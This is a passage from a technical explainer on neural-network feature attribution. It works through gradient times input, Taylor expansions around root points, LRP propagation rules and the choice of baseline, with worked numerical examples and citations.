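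The survey's statement does hold for models that have a gradient everywhere, because a positively homogeneous function that isn't linear has no gradient at the origin. (If the scores only have to add up to f(x) − f(0), f can also include a constant.)

Hesse and colleagues avoid the confusion by calling gradient times input 𝒳-Gradient when the network has no biases. Their comparison lists completeness as a property of 𝒳-Gradient but not of gradient times input in general.

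### Expanding around the root or around the input

Sarpong and Commey also describe gradient times input as the first-order term of an expansion around the origin. An expansion around the origin would use the derivative there, but gradient times input uses the derivative at x. The Taylor formula with a root point x̃ expands around x̃ and evaluates at x. Expanding around x and evaluating at x̃ instead gives

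f(x) − f(x̃) ≈ Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i(x) · (x_i − x̃_i).

A first-order Taylor expansion around the input x multiplies the differences x_i − x̃_i by the gradient at x, while an expansion around the root x̃ multiplies them by the gradient at x̃. On a positively homogeneous network with x̃ = εx, these gradients are equal, so the two expansions give the same scores. As ε approaches zero, these scores approach gradient times input.

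In general, expanding around a point near zero and expanding around the input can give very different scores. For x_1x_2 at (3, 2), expanding around a point very close to zero gives scores of almost 0, because the gradient there is almost zero. Expanding around (3, 2) gives 6 and 6, which add up to 12. The output actually changes by 6, so the first total is much too low and the second is twice the correct value.

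Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output rises with x_1 + x_2 until the sum reaches 1 and then stays level, as in 1 − max(0, 1 − x_1 − x_2). The constants are biases, so the network isn't positively homogeneous. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the gradient is zero, so expanding around the input gives both features 0. Expanding around zero gives each feature 1, for a total of 2. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from zero to the input. The output rises over the first half of that path and is level over the second, so each feature gets 0.5.

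Even on a positively homogeneous network, the expansion around x can mispredict the output when only one feature changes. In the two-neuron example at (3, 2), the second feature has a score of 2. Setting that feature alone to zero raises the output from 5 to 6 instead of lowering it by 2, because (3, 0) lies in a different linear region, where the gradient is (2, −1) instead of (1, 1).

### Do common requirements force this result?

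The agreement between these methods raises the possibility that any reasonable method would have to resemble gradient times input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a theorem of this kind. They consider methods with three properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) for a fixed baseline x′.
- Sensitivity: a feature that never affects the output always gets a score of zero.
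- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the scores for each model.

Let f have continuous second derivatives, and expand it to first order around any point x_0. The expansion is a constant plus a linear function plus a remainder R, and by linearity one can score these parts separately. The constant depends on no feature, so it adds nothing. In the linear function, each term depends on a single feature. Sensitivity gives the other features zero for that term, and completeness then fixes the score of the feature itself. Writing φ_i(x, f) for the score that the method gives feature i, the result is

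φ_i(x, f) = ∂f/∂x_i(x_0) · (x_i − x′_i) + φ_i(x, R).

When x_0 = x and the baseline is all zeros, the first term is gradient times input. The second term is the score the method gives feature i when applied to the remainder.

To limit the second term, Taimeskhanov and Garreau add two assumptions. All features lie between 0 and 1, and similar models get similar scores. More precisely, if the outputs of two models never differ by more than δ, their lists of scores at x differ by at most L · δ, where L can depend on x. If d is the number of features and M is the largest curvature of f over the allowed inputs (the largest operator norm of its Hessian), the list of scores for the remainder has length at most

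L · d · M / 2.

For a linear model, M is zero, so every such method gives exactly gradient times input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and sensitivity are too restrictive and keep only linearity in their own framework.

But the bound is weak for most models. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the bound is about 75,000 times L times M. The remainder can matter even with two features. For x_1x_2 at (1, 1), gradient times input gives 1 and 1, while Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give 0.5 and 0.5.

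Integrated Gradients doesn't meet the condition on similar models, so the bound doesn't apply to it, although the formula with the remainder does. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(1,000,000 · (x_1 − x_2)) to a model changes its output by at most 0.001, but changes the first feature's Integrated Gradients score at (1, 1) by 1,000, because the added term's slope with respect to x_1 is 1,000 everywhere on the straight path from zero to (1, 1).

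Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks and then reducing the smoothing to zero. As they do, the curvature at each kink grows without limit, and so does the bound. The Shapley value has all three properties and treats similar models similarly, but it gives 3.5 and 1.5 in the two-neuron example, where gradient times input gives 3 and 2. Scaling the input down to (0.3, 0.2), which is inside the allowed range, divides all four scores by ten, so the two methods still disagree.

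## How does moving the root point change the explanation?

On a positively homogeneous network, gradient times input is what a first-order expansion gives when the root point lies next to the origin. Most functions have other roots too, and each can divide the same output differently. A single neuron is enough to show this. Take the first neuron of the two-neuron example by itself,

f(x_1, x_2) = max(0, 2x_1 − x_2),

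at the input (3, 2), where the output is 4. The output falls to zero along the whole line x_2 = 2x_1, and any point on that line can serve as the root.

### Finding a root along a direction

Choose a direction v and move from x to x̃ = x − t·v until the output is zero. Write w for the list of weights, here (2, −1), and w · v for the sum of the products w_i v_i. The output at x is w · x, and each unit of t lowers it by w · v, so it reaches zero at t = f(x) / (w · v). The neuron stays active all the way to the root, so its gradient is w and the score of feature i is

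w_i (x_i − x̃_i) = w_i v_i · f(x) / (w · v).

The products w_i v_i add up to w · v, so the scores add up to f(x) for every direction that changes the neuron's sum.

The root lies on the neuron's kink, where the gradient doesn't exist. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the derivation uses the slope from the active side. This amounts to expanding just short of the root and taking the limit, as in the expansion near zero.

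Montavon and colleagues used this formula in 2015 to derive several propagation rules for LRP, each from its own direction v. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, give the direction behind a later one, the γ rule. For the neuron above, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Direction v | Root | Distance from (3, 2) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
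| LRP-0 (gradient times input) | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | 3.61 | 6 and −2 |
| γ rule with γ = 1 | (6, 2) | (0.6, 1.2) | 2.53 | 4.8 and −0.8 |
| z+ rule | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | 2.00 | 4 and 0 |
| z^B rule, features between 0 and 4 | (3, −2) | (1.5, 3) | 1.80 | 3 and 1 |
| w² rule | (2, −1) | (1.4, 2.8) | 1.79 | 3.2 and 0.8 |

Every row adds up to 4 with no remainder, yet the second feature's score ranges from −2 to 1. Its weight is −1, so each unit of x_2 lowers the output by one. The input has x_2 = 2. If the root has x_2 = 0, the input is two units higher, so the score is −2. If the root also has x_2 = 2, the score is 0. If the root has x_2 = 2.8, the input is 0.8 lower, so the score is 0.8. The five explanations don't contradict each other, because each compares the input with a different point.

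### What each rule compares the input with

LRP-0 shrinks all features at the same rate until they reach zero. Its scores measure how each feature moved the output compared with an all-zero input. Whether this comparison is useful depends on what zero represents in the data.

The z+ rule lowers only the features with positive weights and leaves the others unchanged. It holds whatever inhibits the neuron fixed and divides the output among the exciting features in proportion to x_i w_i, so features with negative weights get nothing. For non-negative inputs, this is the same as an older rule, the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

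The w² rule uses the smallest input change that switches the neuron off, which is a move along the weights. Each feature's score is the amount its part of that change would lower the output. The shares are proportional to the squared weights, 4 to 1 in the example, and the input affects the scores only through the size of the output. At (2, 0) the output is also 4, so the scores are again 3.2 and 0.8, even though the second feature is zero. The nearest root from there is (0.4, 0.8), so the second feature scores 0.8 because raising it from 0 to 0.8 would lower the output by that amount.

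The z^B rule is for features with known limits, such as pixel values. It looks for the root point in the direction of the allowed input that suppresses the neuron most, which is (0, 4) if both features must lie between 0 and 4. The scores measure how far each feature is from its value in that input.

The γ rule shrinks every feature, but those with positive weights shrink 1 + γ times as fast. With γ = 0 it is LRP-0, and as γ goes to infinity it becomes the z+ rule, a known result that *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) restates. Intermediate values of γ give a compromise between these two rules that doesn't correspond to a natural question of its own.

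The reason for using it is that it limits cancellation. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) gives a formula for this. Let c be the total size of a neuron's negative contributions divided by the total of its positive ones. Ignoring signs, the scores then add up to

1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

times the output. In the example c is 1/3, so this total falls from 8 at γ = 0 to 5.6 at γ = 1 and approaches 4. The effect is much larger when the contributions nearly cancel. A neuron with contributions of 100 and −99 has an output of 1, which LRP-0 divides into 100 and −99. With γ = 1 the scores are about 1.98 and −0.98.

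Adding a small constant to the denominator, as in the LRP-ε rule, also corresponds to choosing a particular expansion point. Samek, Arras and colleagues identify this point as δx, with δ = ε / (f(x) + ε), in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. For ε = 1, the neuron above is expanded around (0.6, 0.4), where the output is 0.8, so this point is not a root. The scores are 4.8 and −1.6, in the same proportion as 6 and −2, and 0.8 of the output stays unassigned. With the same ε, a neuron with an output of 0.1 would pass on only about 9% of that output. The rule therefore keeps the proportions within each neuron unchanged but reduces the influence of weakly active neurons.

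### Every set of scores has a root

The choice isn't limited to the rules that have names. If no weight is zero, then for any scores s_1, …, s_d that add up to f(x), the point with

x̃_i = x_i − s_i / w_i

is a root that produces exactly those scores. Someone who wanted scores of −96 and 100 in the example could expand around (51, 102).

The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1, for example, assigns twice the output to the positive contributions and minus the output to the negative ones, which gives 8 and −4. In a table of LRP rules, Samek and colleagues mark the αβ rule as not derivable from a Taylor expansion except when α = 1 and β = 0. For this neuron, however, the root (−1, −2) gives the same values. Finding a root that reproduces a rule's values therefore doesn't justify the rule without a reason why that root is the right comparison.

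Limits on the inputs narrow the choice of root. If the features are outputs of earlier ReLUs, they can't be negative, so the neuron could never receive a root with negative entries. Requiring x̃_i ≥ 0 means that a feature with a positive weight can score at most w_i x_i, and a feature with a negative weight at least w_i x_i. In the example, the first score can't exceed 6 and the second can't be below −2. Gradient times input reaches all of these bounds at once, so it gives features with positive weights the highest scores that any non-negative root allows, and features with negative weights the lowest.

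Samek and colleagues object that a root near zero is usually far from the input and doesn't put the prediction in context, "causing spurious negative relevance scores". For one neuron, "spurious" is too strong. Setting the second feature to zero raises the output from 4 to 6, so −2 is the correct score for a comparison with zero. The objection is stronger when large scores of opposite sign nearly cancel, as with 100 and −99, because a closer root would then give much smaller scores for the same small output.

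Montavon and colleagues choose the rule based on which values the input features can take. They use w² if the features can be any real number, z+ if they can't be negative, and z^B if they have both lower and upper limits. The w² rule doesn't suit ReLU activations, which can't be negative, because it uses the nearest root, which can have negative entries. For example, a neuron with weights (2, 1) and input (1, 0) has its nearest root at (0.2, −0.4).

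Sixt and Landgraf reply that the input domain doesn't single out one root. The example supports this, since the roots (0, 0), (0.6, 1.2), (1, 2) and (1.4, 2.8) are all non-negative. Sixt and Landgraf also write that the γ rule can place the root outside the non-negative range, but this can't happen for a neuron without a bias. The rule multiplies each feature that has a positive weight by 1 − (1 + γ)f / (f + γp), where p is the sum of the positive contributions. This factor is never negative because p is never smaller than the output f. Features with negative weights shrink less, so they stay non-negative too.

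In practice, results have guided the choice more than theory has. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that LRP-ε has worked well for language, while the αβ and γ rules have worked better for the convolutional layers of image models.

### Why the nearest root gives no negative scores

The w² rule gave both features positive scores, although one of them has a negative weight. The same happens for any smooth function with a nonzero gradient at the nearest root. Suppose that f(x) is positive and that x̃ is the root closest to x. Every point closer to x than x̃ then has a positive output, because a path from x to a negative output would have to cross a nearer root. If the gradient at x̃ pointed anywhere other than straight at x, some small step from x̃ to a point closer to x would make the output negative, which is impossible. So x −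 x̃ = c · ∇f(x̃) for some positive number c, and the score of feature i is

∂f/∂x_i(x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i) = c · (∂f/∂x_i(x̃))².

The squared weights make every feature's score non-negative. Moving from the input to the nearest root lowers the features that raise the output and raises those that lower it. Both changes reduce the output, so both kinds of feature receive positive scores.

The condition on the gradient matters because a smooth function that never drops below zero has a minimum at each of its roots. Its gradient there is zero, which makes all the scores zero. A ReLU avoids this only because the derivation takes the slope from the active side of the kink.

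Montavon and colleagues require a good heatmap to have no negative scores, and acknowledge that this assumes no pixel counts against the detected object. Bach and colleagues, a group with largely the same members, had earlier considered a rule that gives every feature the same sign as the output, and judged it unrealistic for many classification problems. Scores computed from the nearest root point can't show that a feature counted against the output, even when the network has learned to use it that way.

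### Squared gradients as an expansion very close to the input

Sensitivity analysis, which scores each feature by its squared derivative, also fits into the Taylor framework. Montavon and colleagues obtain it by expanding around a point a tiny step from x in the direction in which the output falls fastest, x − δ∇f(x). If the gradient doesn't change over that step, the expansion is

f(x) = f(x − δ∇f(x)) + Σ_i δ · (∂f/∂x_i)².

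With δ = 0.01, the expansion point for the example neuron is (2.98, 2.01). The output there is 3.95, and the first-order terms are 0.04 and 0.01. Nearly all of the output is therefore not attributed to any feature, and only the ratio between the first-order terms is informative.

Increasing δ to 0.8 moves the expansion point to (1.4, 2.8), the nearest root, and the terms grow to 3.2 and 0.8. For a single neuron, the w² rule is therefore sensitivity analysis multiplied by a constant that makes the scores add up to the output. Scores can satisfy completeness in this way and still describe what would change the output rather than what makes it up. In a network, the two methods can differ by more than a constant factor, because the gradient may change between the input and the root.

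### What makes a good root

Montavon and colleagues say the root point x̃ should have an output of zero, be close to x, be a possible input, and differ from x only in what the network detects. In their example, x̃ is the photograph x with the building blurred. Since x − x̃ is zero outside the building, the trees and the sky get scores of zero whatever the gradient is.

Two or more roots may be equally close to the input. For example, the function min(x_1, x_2) at (2, 2) has two nearest roots, (0, 2) and (2, 0). Expanding around the first gives scores of 2 and 0, and expanding around the second gives 0 and 2. Bach and colleagues suggest averaging over such roots, which gives scores of 1 and 1. One has to average the scores and not the roots, because the point halfway between the roots is (1, 1), where the output is 1, not 0.

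For a whole network, there is usually no formula for the nearest root. Finding it takes a numerical search that repeatedly evaluates the network and its gradient. The search may also miss the nearest root and settle on one that is only closer than the other roots around it.

A search that finds a root point can be worse than one that fails, because the root may be an *adversarial example*, an image with changes too small for people to see that alter the output drastically. Samek and colleagues show such a reference point for the image classifier VGG-16, which looks the same as the original picture but gives a very different output. They attribute this partly to the number of pixels, 50,176 in a picture of 224 by 224. If the output had a slope of 0.01 with respect to each pixel, changing every pixel by 0.02 in the right direction would move the output by about 10. The nearest root is therefore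 likely to be an adversarial example, while a picture with the building blurred is much further away. Staying close to the original can conflict with removing only the object, and a search that measures distance pixel by pixel will favour closeness.

The gradient at the root can also be unreliable. Samek and colleagues ran VGG-16 on successive video frames of a weightlifter and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. Attribution scores based on such a gradient would change sharply from frame to frame while the prediction hardly changed. Samek and colleagues add that a prediction combines effects that respond to small changes in the image with others that respond only to large ones, and a single gradient at one root can't describe both.

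Montavon and colleagues tried the nearest root on a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had learned to detect whether one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3. Their approximate root was the nearest point where the output was below a tenth of its original value. Most of the scores fell on the correct digit, but they left a large part of the output unexplained. The output at the approximate root accounts for less than a tenth of the original, so most of the unexplained part must be the Taylor remainder.

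For comparison, they gave each hidden neuron its own root point. With the w² and z^B rules, the scores added up to the full output but were more blurred. The w² scores didn't line up exactly with the digits, as expected, because the rule ignores individual pixel values. Sensitivity analysis gave considerable scores to the empty border of the image.

### The root has to share the input's linear region

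The remainder in that experiment is large because the expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root lies in the input's linear region or on its edge. Sixt and Landgraf consider this the general problem behind the others, because the regions are tiny in deep networks. A region as narrow as those Hanin and Rolnick measured may well contain no root.

They also checked where the roots of the LRP rules end up. For 1,000 random inputs to an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons, they computed the roots that four of the rules imply at each layer. All four rules placed some of the roots in a different linear region from the input. At some of the roots, the network's output was the same as at the input.

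The two-neuron network shows how this happens. Its output is

max(0, 2x_1 − x_2) + max(0, −x_1 + 2x_2),

which is 5 at (3, 2), where both neurons are active and the gradient is (1, 1). If the gradient stayed the same, the nearest root would be (0.5, −0.5). But on the way there the second neuron switches off, at (2, 1). The output at (0.5, −0.5) is 1.5, not 0, so the point isn't a root.

The formula for one neuron does not reveal this. Inserting the gradient (1, 1) and the direction (1, 1) gives scores of 2.5 and 2.5, which add up to 5. They are complete because they describe the linear function x_1 + x_2, which has a root at (0.5, −0.5). A correct Taylor expansion of the network around that point uses the gradient there, (2, −1), so the first-order terms are 5 and −2.5. The network's value at that point is 1.5, and the remainder is 1.

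Where both neurons are active, x_1 and x_2 are positive, so x_1 + x_2 can reach zero only at the origin. The origin, approached along the ray through x, is therefore the only root that shares a linear region with (3, 2), and it gives the gradient times input scores, 3 and 2. Unlike the single neuron, this network leaves no choice of root within the region, because the region is a wedge that meets the zero level at one point instead of along a whole line.

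The origin is also the whole network's nearest root to (3, 2), but the argument for non-negative scores doesn't apply because the gradient doesn't exist at the origin. At (3, 1) only the first neuron is active. The output is 5, the gradient is (2, −1), and the nearest root is again the origin, which gives scores of 6 and −1. This region has other roots on its edge, the points (−r, −2r) for positive r. They give scores of 6 + 2r and −1 − 2r, so moving away from the origin makes the second feature's score more negative. If the features can't be negative, those roots are excluded, and gradient times input is the only exact explanation left.

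## What does it mean to use an all-zero input as the reference?

Most of the propagation rules correspond to a root that the user can choose. Gradient times input always uses zero as the reference, because it multiplies the derivative by x_i rather than by a difference x_i − x̃_i. The meaning of zero depends on the data encoding, which people usually choose for reasons unrelated to explanation.

### Features with the value zero

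A feature whose value is zero gets a score of zero, whatever the derivative is. At (3, 0), the two-neuron network max(0, 2x_1 − x_2) + max(0, −x_1 + 2x_2) outputs 6, and the two features get scores of 6 and 0. The output still depends on the second feature, since raising that feature to 2 lowers the output to 5.

The score of 0 correctly measures what the feature adds compared with a value of zero, but it is misleading when zero is informative. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a hypothetical medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a reading of zero, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives blood sugar a score of zero, although such a reading would be fatal. Gradient times input does the same.

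In images, black pixels score zero even when they make up the object. Any other single-colour baseline likewise gives a score of zero to pixels of that colour. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns of this problem with constant baselines in flood detection from radar images, where calm water looks dark.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. In recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, a disease can show up as low values where normal contractions are missing. An all-zero baseline is close to those values, so it suppresses the attribution scores where the disease is visible.

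### Where the encoding puts zero

In raw pixel values, zero is black. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour of the training images, so that zero represents that colour and black pixels become negative. Gradient times input can then give nonzero scores to black areas, but always gives zero to areas of the average colour.

Pipelines often also divide each value by a constant. If the weights compensate, the score stays the same, because the derivative grows by the same factor as the value shrinks. The same holds for converting a length from metres to centimetres, but converting a temperature from Celsius to kelvin changes its score because it moves the zero.

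In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) isolated the effect of such a shift. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, kept the weights, and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. The two networks have the same output and gradient for every digit, and both are 98.3% accurate.

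The plain gradient therefore produced identical explanations for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. In the second encoding, the white strokes of a digit have the value 0, so they score zero, while the black background has the value −1 and can get a nonzero score. Basic LRP's explanations also changed. Those from Integrated Gradients changed when the baseline was all zeros in both encodings, but not when it was a black image, because the pixel values of a black image shift with the data.

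The two-neuron network shows the same effect. Suppose that the average input is (3, 3) and that a developer subtracts it from the data. The input (3, 2) becomes (0, −1), and each neuron needs a bias of 3 to compensate:

g(z_1, z_2) = max(0, 2z_1 − z_2 + 3) + max(0, −z_1 + 2z_2 + 3).

At (0, −1) the neurons give 4 and 1, as before. The output is still 5 and the gradient is still (1, 1), but the scores are 0 and −1 instead of 3 and 2.

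The new scores instead compare the output, 5, with the output for the average input, 6. They are 0 and −1 because only the second feature differs from its average, and it is one lower. Their sum exactly equals the difference in output here because (3, 2) and (3, 3) lie in the same linear region. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell which of the two comparisons they describe.

If the developer subtracts c_i from feature i, that feature's score becomes (x_i − c_i) · ∂f/∂x_i. The shift can differ from pixel to pixel, so a suitable choice of shifts could make almost any pattern appear in the explanation, wherever the gradient isn't zero, without changing any predictions.

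The compensating biases also break positive homogeneity. Doubling the input from (0, −1) to (0, −2) changes the neurons' outputs to 5 and 0, so the network's output stays at 5 instead of rising to 10. The function still scales along rays, but they now start at (−3, −3), where the shift moved the original all-zero input. Measuring each feature from that point, with (z_i + 3) · ∂g/∂z_i, gives scores of 3 and 2 again. A network trained without biases on the shifted data instead scales around the new zero, and its scores compare each image with one of uniform average colour.

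### Is zero neutral?

A network without biases outputs zero for an all-zero input, so the scores account for the whole output and there is no need to search for a root. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) argues that a neutral baseline must lie on the decision boundary, where the network prefers no class, and proposes a search for such points. In a classifier without biases, an all-zero input is already on the boundary because every class score is zero.

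Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) apply a similar test in *Back to the Baseline*. Given an image made up entirely of the baseline, the network should score all classes nearly equally. Most of the baselines they checked failed, because the network confidently predicted some class. An all-zero image passes automatically if the network has no biases.

A positively homogeneous network outputs zero for an all-zero input because of its architecture, whatever zero means in the data. For example, a medical model without biases would give a risk score of zero to a patient whose readings are all zero. If its developer had subtracted the average readings before training, the average patient would get that score instead. So an output of zero is weak evidence that an input contains no information.

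Geiger and colleagues call a near-zero output "basic missingness" and say a baseline should also be a plausible input and close to the input being explained. Montavon and colleagues set nearly the same conditions for a good root. An all-zero image is usually neither plausible nor close to the input being explained.

Sarpong and Commey also object that the straight path from an all-zero baseline starts among inputs unlike the training data, where training doesn't constrain the gradient. This matters for Integrated Gradients on ordinary networks, but not on positively homogeneous ones, because their gradient doesn't change along that path.

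The problem can be large in language models, where the gradient does change along the path. These models represent each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and a list of zeros corresponds to no word. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that gradients near the baseline were so large that this unfamiliar part of the path dominated the Integrated Gradients scores.

Some language models have a better baseline than the all-zero input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains a model trained to fill in masked words, and uses the mask's embedding as the baseline. The mask appeared constantly in training, and the model learned to treat it as missing information. Models trained only to predict the next word have no such symbol.

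In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) test four baselines: an all-zero embedding, the mask embedding, the padding embedding and the average word embedding. They want the output at the baseline to be as close to zero as possible, so that the scores add up to the prediction. Meeting this criterion doesn't establish that the baseline means "no word".

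### Blurred, averaged and sampled baselines

The black image is still the usual baseline for pictures. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) use it as standard practice for the path methods they compare in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. With a nonzero baseline on a positively homogeneous network, the path to the input no longer follows a ray from the origin, so the gradient can change along it and a single backward pass is not enough to compute the attribution.

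Sturmfels and colleagues examine several alternatives for an image classifier, and each has its own weakness:

- The image furthest from the input within the allowed pixel range differs from it almost everywhere, which removes the blind spot. But it contains a lot of information about the original, so it doesn't represent missing information.
- A blurred copy resembles the input wherever neighbouring pixels are alike, so it favours edges and fine texture over smooth areas.
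- Random noise matches some pixels by chance, and those pixels get low scores.

Averaging the scores over many baselines reduces the accidental matches. *Expected Gradients* averages over training images, which are at least real inputs, but it needs more samples to converge. Sturmfels and colleagues don't name a best baseline.

Averaging the inputs first and using the result as a single baseline is different, because the average may be a state that never occurs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection whose state circles around two separate lobes. With the average state as the baseline, all variables appeared unimportant near the centre, as expected for inputs close to the baseline. The paper describes having to name a baseline as an advantage, because the choice specifies which question the explanation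 answers.

For each patient, Geiger and colleagues generated a version of the scan without the disease to use as the baseline. They then measured the share of the Integrated Gradients scores that fell outside the region labeled as diseased in the datasets, where a lower share is better.

| Baseline | Oesophagus pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
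| All ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred scan | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Training images, scores averaged | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Generated healthy scan (autoencoder) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Generated healthy scan (diffusion model) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Zero was one of the best standard baselines for brain scans but one of the worst for chest X-rays. The generated scans did best overall, but at least 60% of the scores still fell outside the marked region. Part of their advantage comes from the generator, which decides where the two scans differ. The generator can't explain all of it, because the plain difference between the scans did much worse, with 87% to 97% outside the region. The measure assumes that the classifier relies on the marked region, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that it may use information from elsewhere.

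The best baseline can also depend on the method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored explanations of 500 ImageNet pictures by adding and removing the highest-scoring pixels first. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy, where higher is better. The paper's own method, which follows a curved path that introduces coarse structure before fine detail, scored 0.345 with zeros, 0.325 with the average colour and 0.314 with the blurred copy, reversing the order.

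Tests of this kind also need a baseline, because something has to replace the removed pixels. Picard and colleagues show that this choice can determine which method scores best, even for a linear model. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, the output falls by w_i x_i, so ranking features by gradient times input is optimal. If it means adding random noise, the size of the change depends only on the weight, and they find that the plain gradient is optimal. When they ranked more than 15 methods on an ImageNet classifier by how fast the output fell, the ranking also depended strongly on the replacement. A good result for gradient times input in a test that sets pixels to zero is therefore partly due to the choice of zero as the replacement.

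### Reference values in regression

Regression models predict quantities such as prices or ages, for which zero is rarely a natural reference. For example, a user may want to know why a model values an item at 1,200 dollars instead of the usual 1,000. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that users should supply such a reference value, ỹ, as part of their question. The scores should then add up to f(x) − ỹ, in the same unit as the prediction.

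Subtracting ỹ from the output doesn't achieve this for gradient times input. The constant doesn't change the derivatives, so the scores still add up to f(x). On a positively homogeneous network, if ỹ lies between zero and f(x), one can instead expand around the point εx where the output equals ỹ. This multiplies every score by (f(x) − ỹ) / f(x), so the proportions stay the same however close the reference is to the prediction. The reference value alone doesn't determine the explanation, because other points with the output ỹ can give different proportions.

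Letzgus and colleagues use an auction to show why the proportions should change with the reference. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the model predicts the higher bid. If the reference is a price of zero, both bidders deserve credit, because the item would sell for 900 even without the first. Their Shapley values are 650 and 450. If the reference is the seller's base price of 1,000, only the first bidder contributes to the gain of 100, since the second wouldn't pay that much. Gradient times input gives 1,100 and 0 in the first case and, after rescaling, 100 and 0 in the second. These attributions are correct for the base price but omit the second bidder's contribution when the reference is zero.

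One proposal for LRP is to rewrite the last layers of the network without changing what it computes. In the auction, a network can compute the price as half the sum of the bids plus half their difference, or 1,000 + 100. The z+ rule then gives the bidders 650 and 450, the same as the Shapley values. Rescaled to the gain of 100, these become about 59 and 41.

The rewriting counts each neuron's activation in the explanation only up to a common level, chosen so that the counted parts account for exactly f(x) − ỹ. Here the neuron for the sum and the neuron for the difference each account for 50. The z+ rule splits the sum neuron's 50 into 27.5 for the higher bidder and 22.5 for the lower, and gives all of the difference neuron's 50 to the higher bidder. The totals are 77.5 and 22.5, which is closer to the desired 100 and 0. On five small datasets, the rewritten networks' scores had an error over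 22% lower than rescaled scores, measured against Shapley values.

Letzgus and colleagues also applied the rewriting to a network that predicts age from photographs of faces. Compared with age 10, all the facial features of a 96-year-old added to the predicted age, but compared with age 80, mainly the area around the eyes did.

For a model of molecular energies, they retrained the network around a new reference instead. Single atoms received most of the energy when the reference was zero. When it was the average energy per atom, the bonds stood out, and stronger bonds received more, as chemists would expect. But retraining changed the predictions. For one stretched bond, the two networks predicted energy changes of 1.45 and 2.46 electronvolts. Some of the difference between the explanations may therefore come from the new network rather than the new reference.

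## What happens when every layer gets its own root point?

*Deep Taylor decomposition* uses a separate root point for each neuron instead of one reference for the whole network, such as a black image, a blurred copy or a generated healthy scan. It first divides the output among the neurons of the last hidden layer. It then expands each neuron's score around that neuron's root point to divide the score among the neurons in the layer below, and repeats this down to the input.

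Montavon and colleagues proposed the method in 2015 to avoid the slow and unreliable search for a root of the whole network. Samek and colleagues later described adversarial roots and noisy gradients, which are further reasons to avoid that search.

A function of one variable shows how depth produces this noise. Let

g(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 0.5),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Ten layers of g, each taking the previous layer's output as its input, still produce a number between 0 and 1. But the slope of the whole stack is 1,024 or −1,024, and it changes sign about every 0.001. An expansion of the whole stack has to use one of these slopes, while each layer alone has only the slopes 2 and −2.

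### Dividing the output one layer at a time

Let R_j be the score of neuron j, written as a function of the activations a in the layer below, and let ã^(j) be the root chosen for that neuron. Neuron i in the layer below then gets

R_i = Σ_j ∂R_j/∂a_i(ã^(j)) · (a_i − ã_i^(j)).

If all these expansions are complete, the scores in each layer add up to f(x). Montavon and colleagues hoped that each step would also be easier than the original problem. In a cat detector, the expansions in the top layers only have to identify the neurons that represent the cat, and those in the bottom layer only have to identify the pixels that activate those neurons.

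The two-neuron network max(0, 2x_1 − x_2) + max(0, −x_1 + 2x_2) shows what separate roots add. At (3, 2), a single expansion is exact only around the origin, approached along the ray through the input, and gives the inputs scores of 3 and 2. The layer-by-layer method starts by expanding the sum of the two activations, which are 4 and 1. Activations can't be negative, so the only root in this layer is (0, 0), and the neurons get scores of 4 and 1.

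Each neuron now has a whole line of possible roots. The z+ rule, which lowers only the features with positive weights, gives the first neuron the root (1, 2) and the second the root (3, 1.5). The first neuron passes its 4 to the first feature, and the second passes its 1 to the second feature. The final scores are therefore 4 and 1, which no single expansion of this network can produce without a remainder.

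### A factor treated as constant

In the two-neuron network, each hidden neuron's score equals its activation, so the next expansion can use an exact formula. In a deeper network, the score also depends on how the layers above use the activation. The survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) expresses the score as a product, R_j = a_j · c_j, where c_j contains the entire contribution from the layers above.

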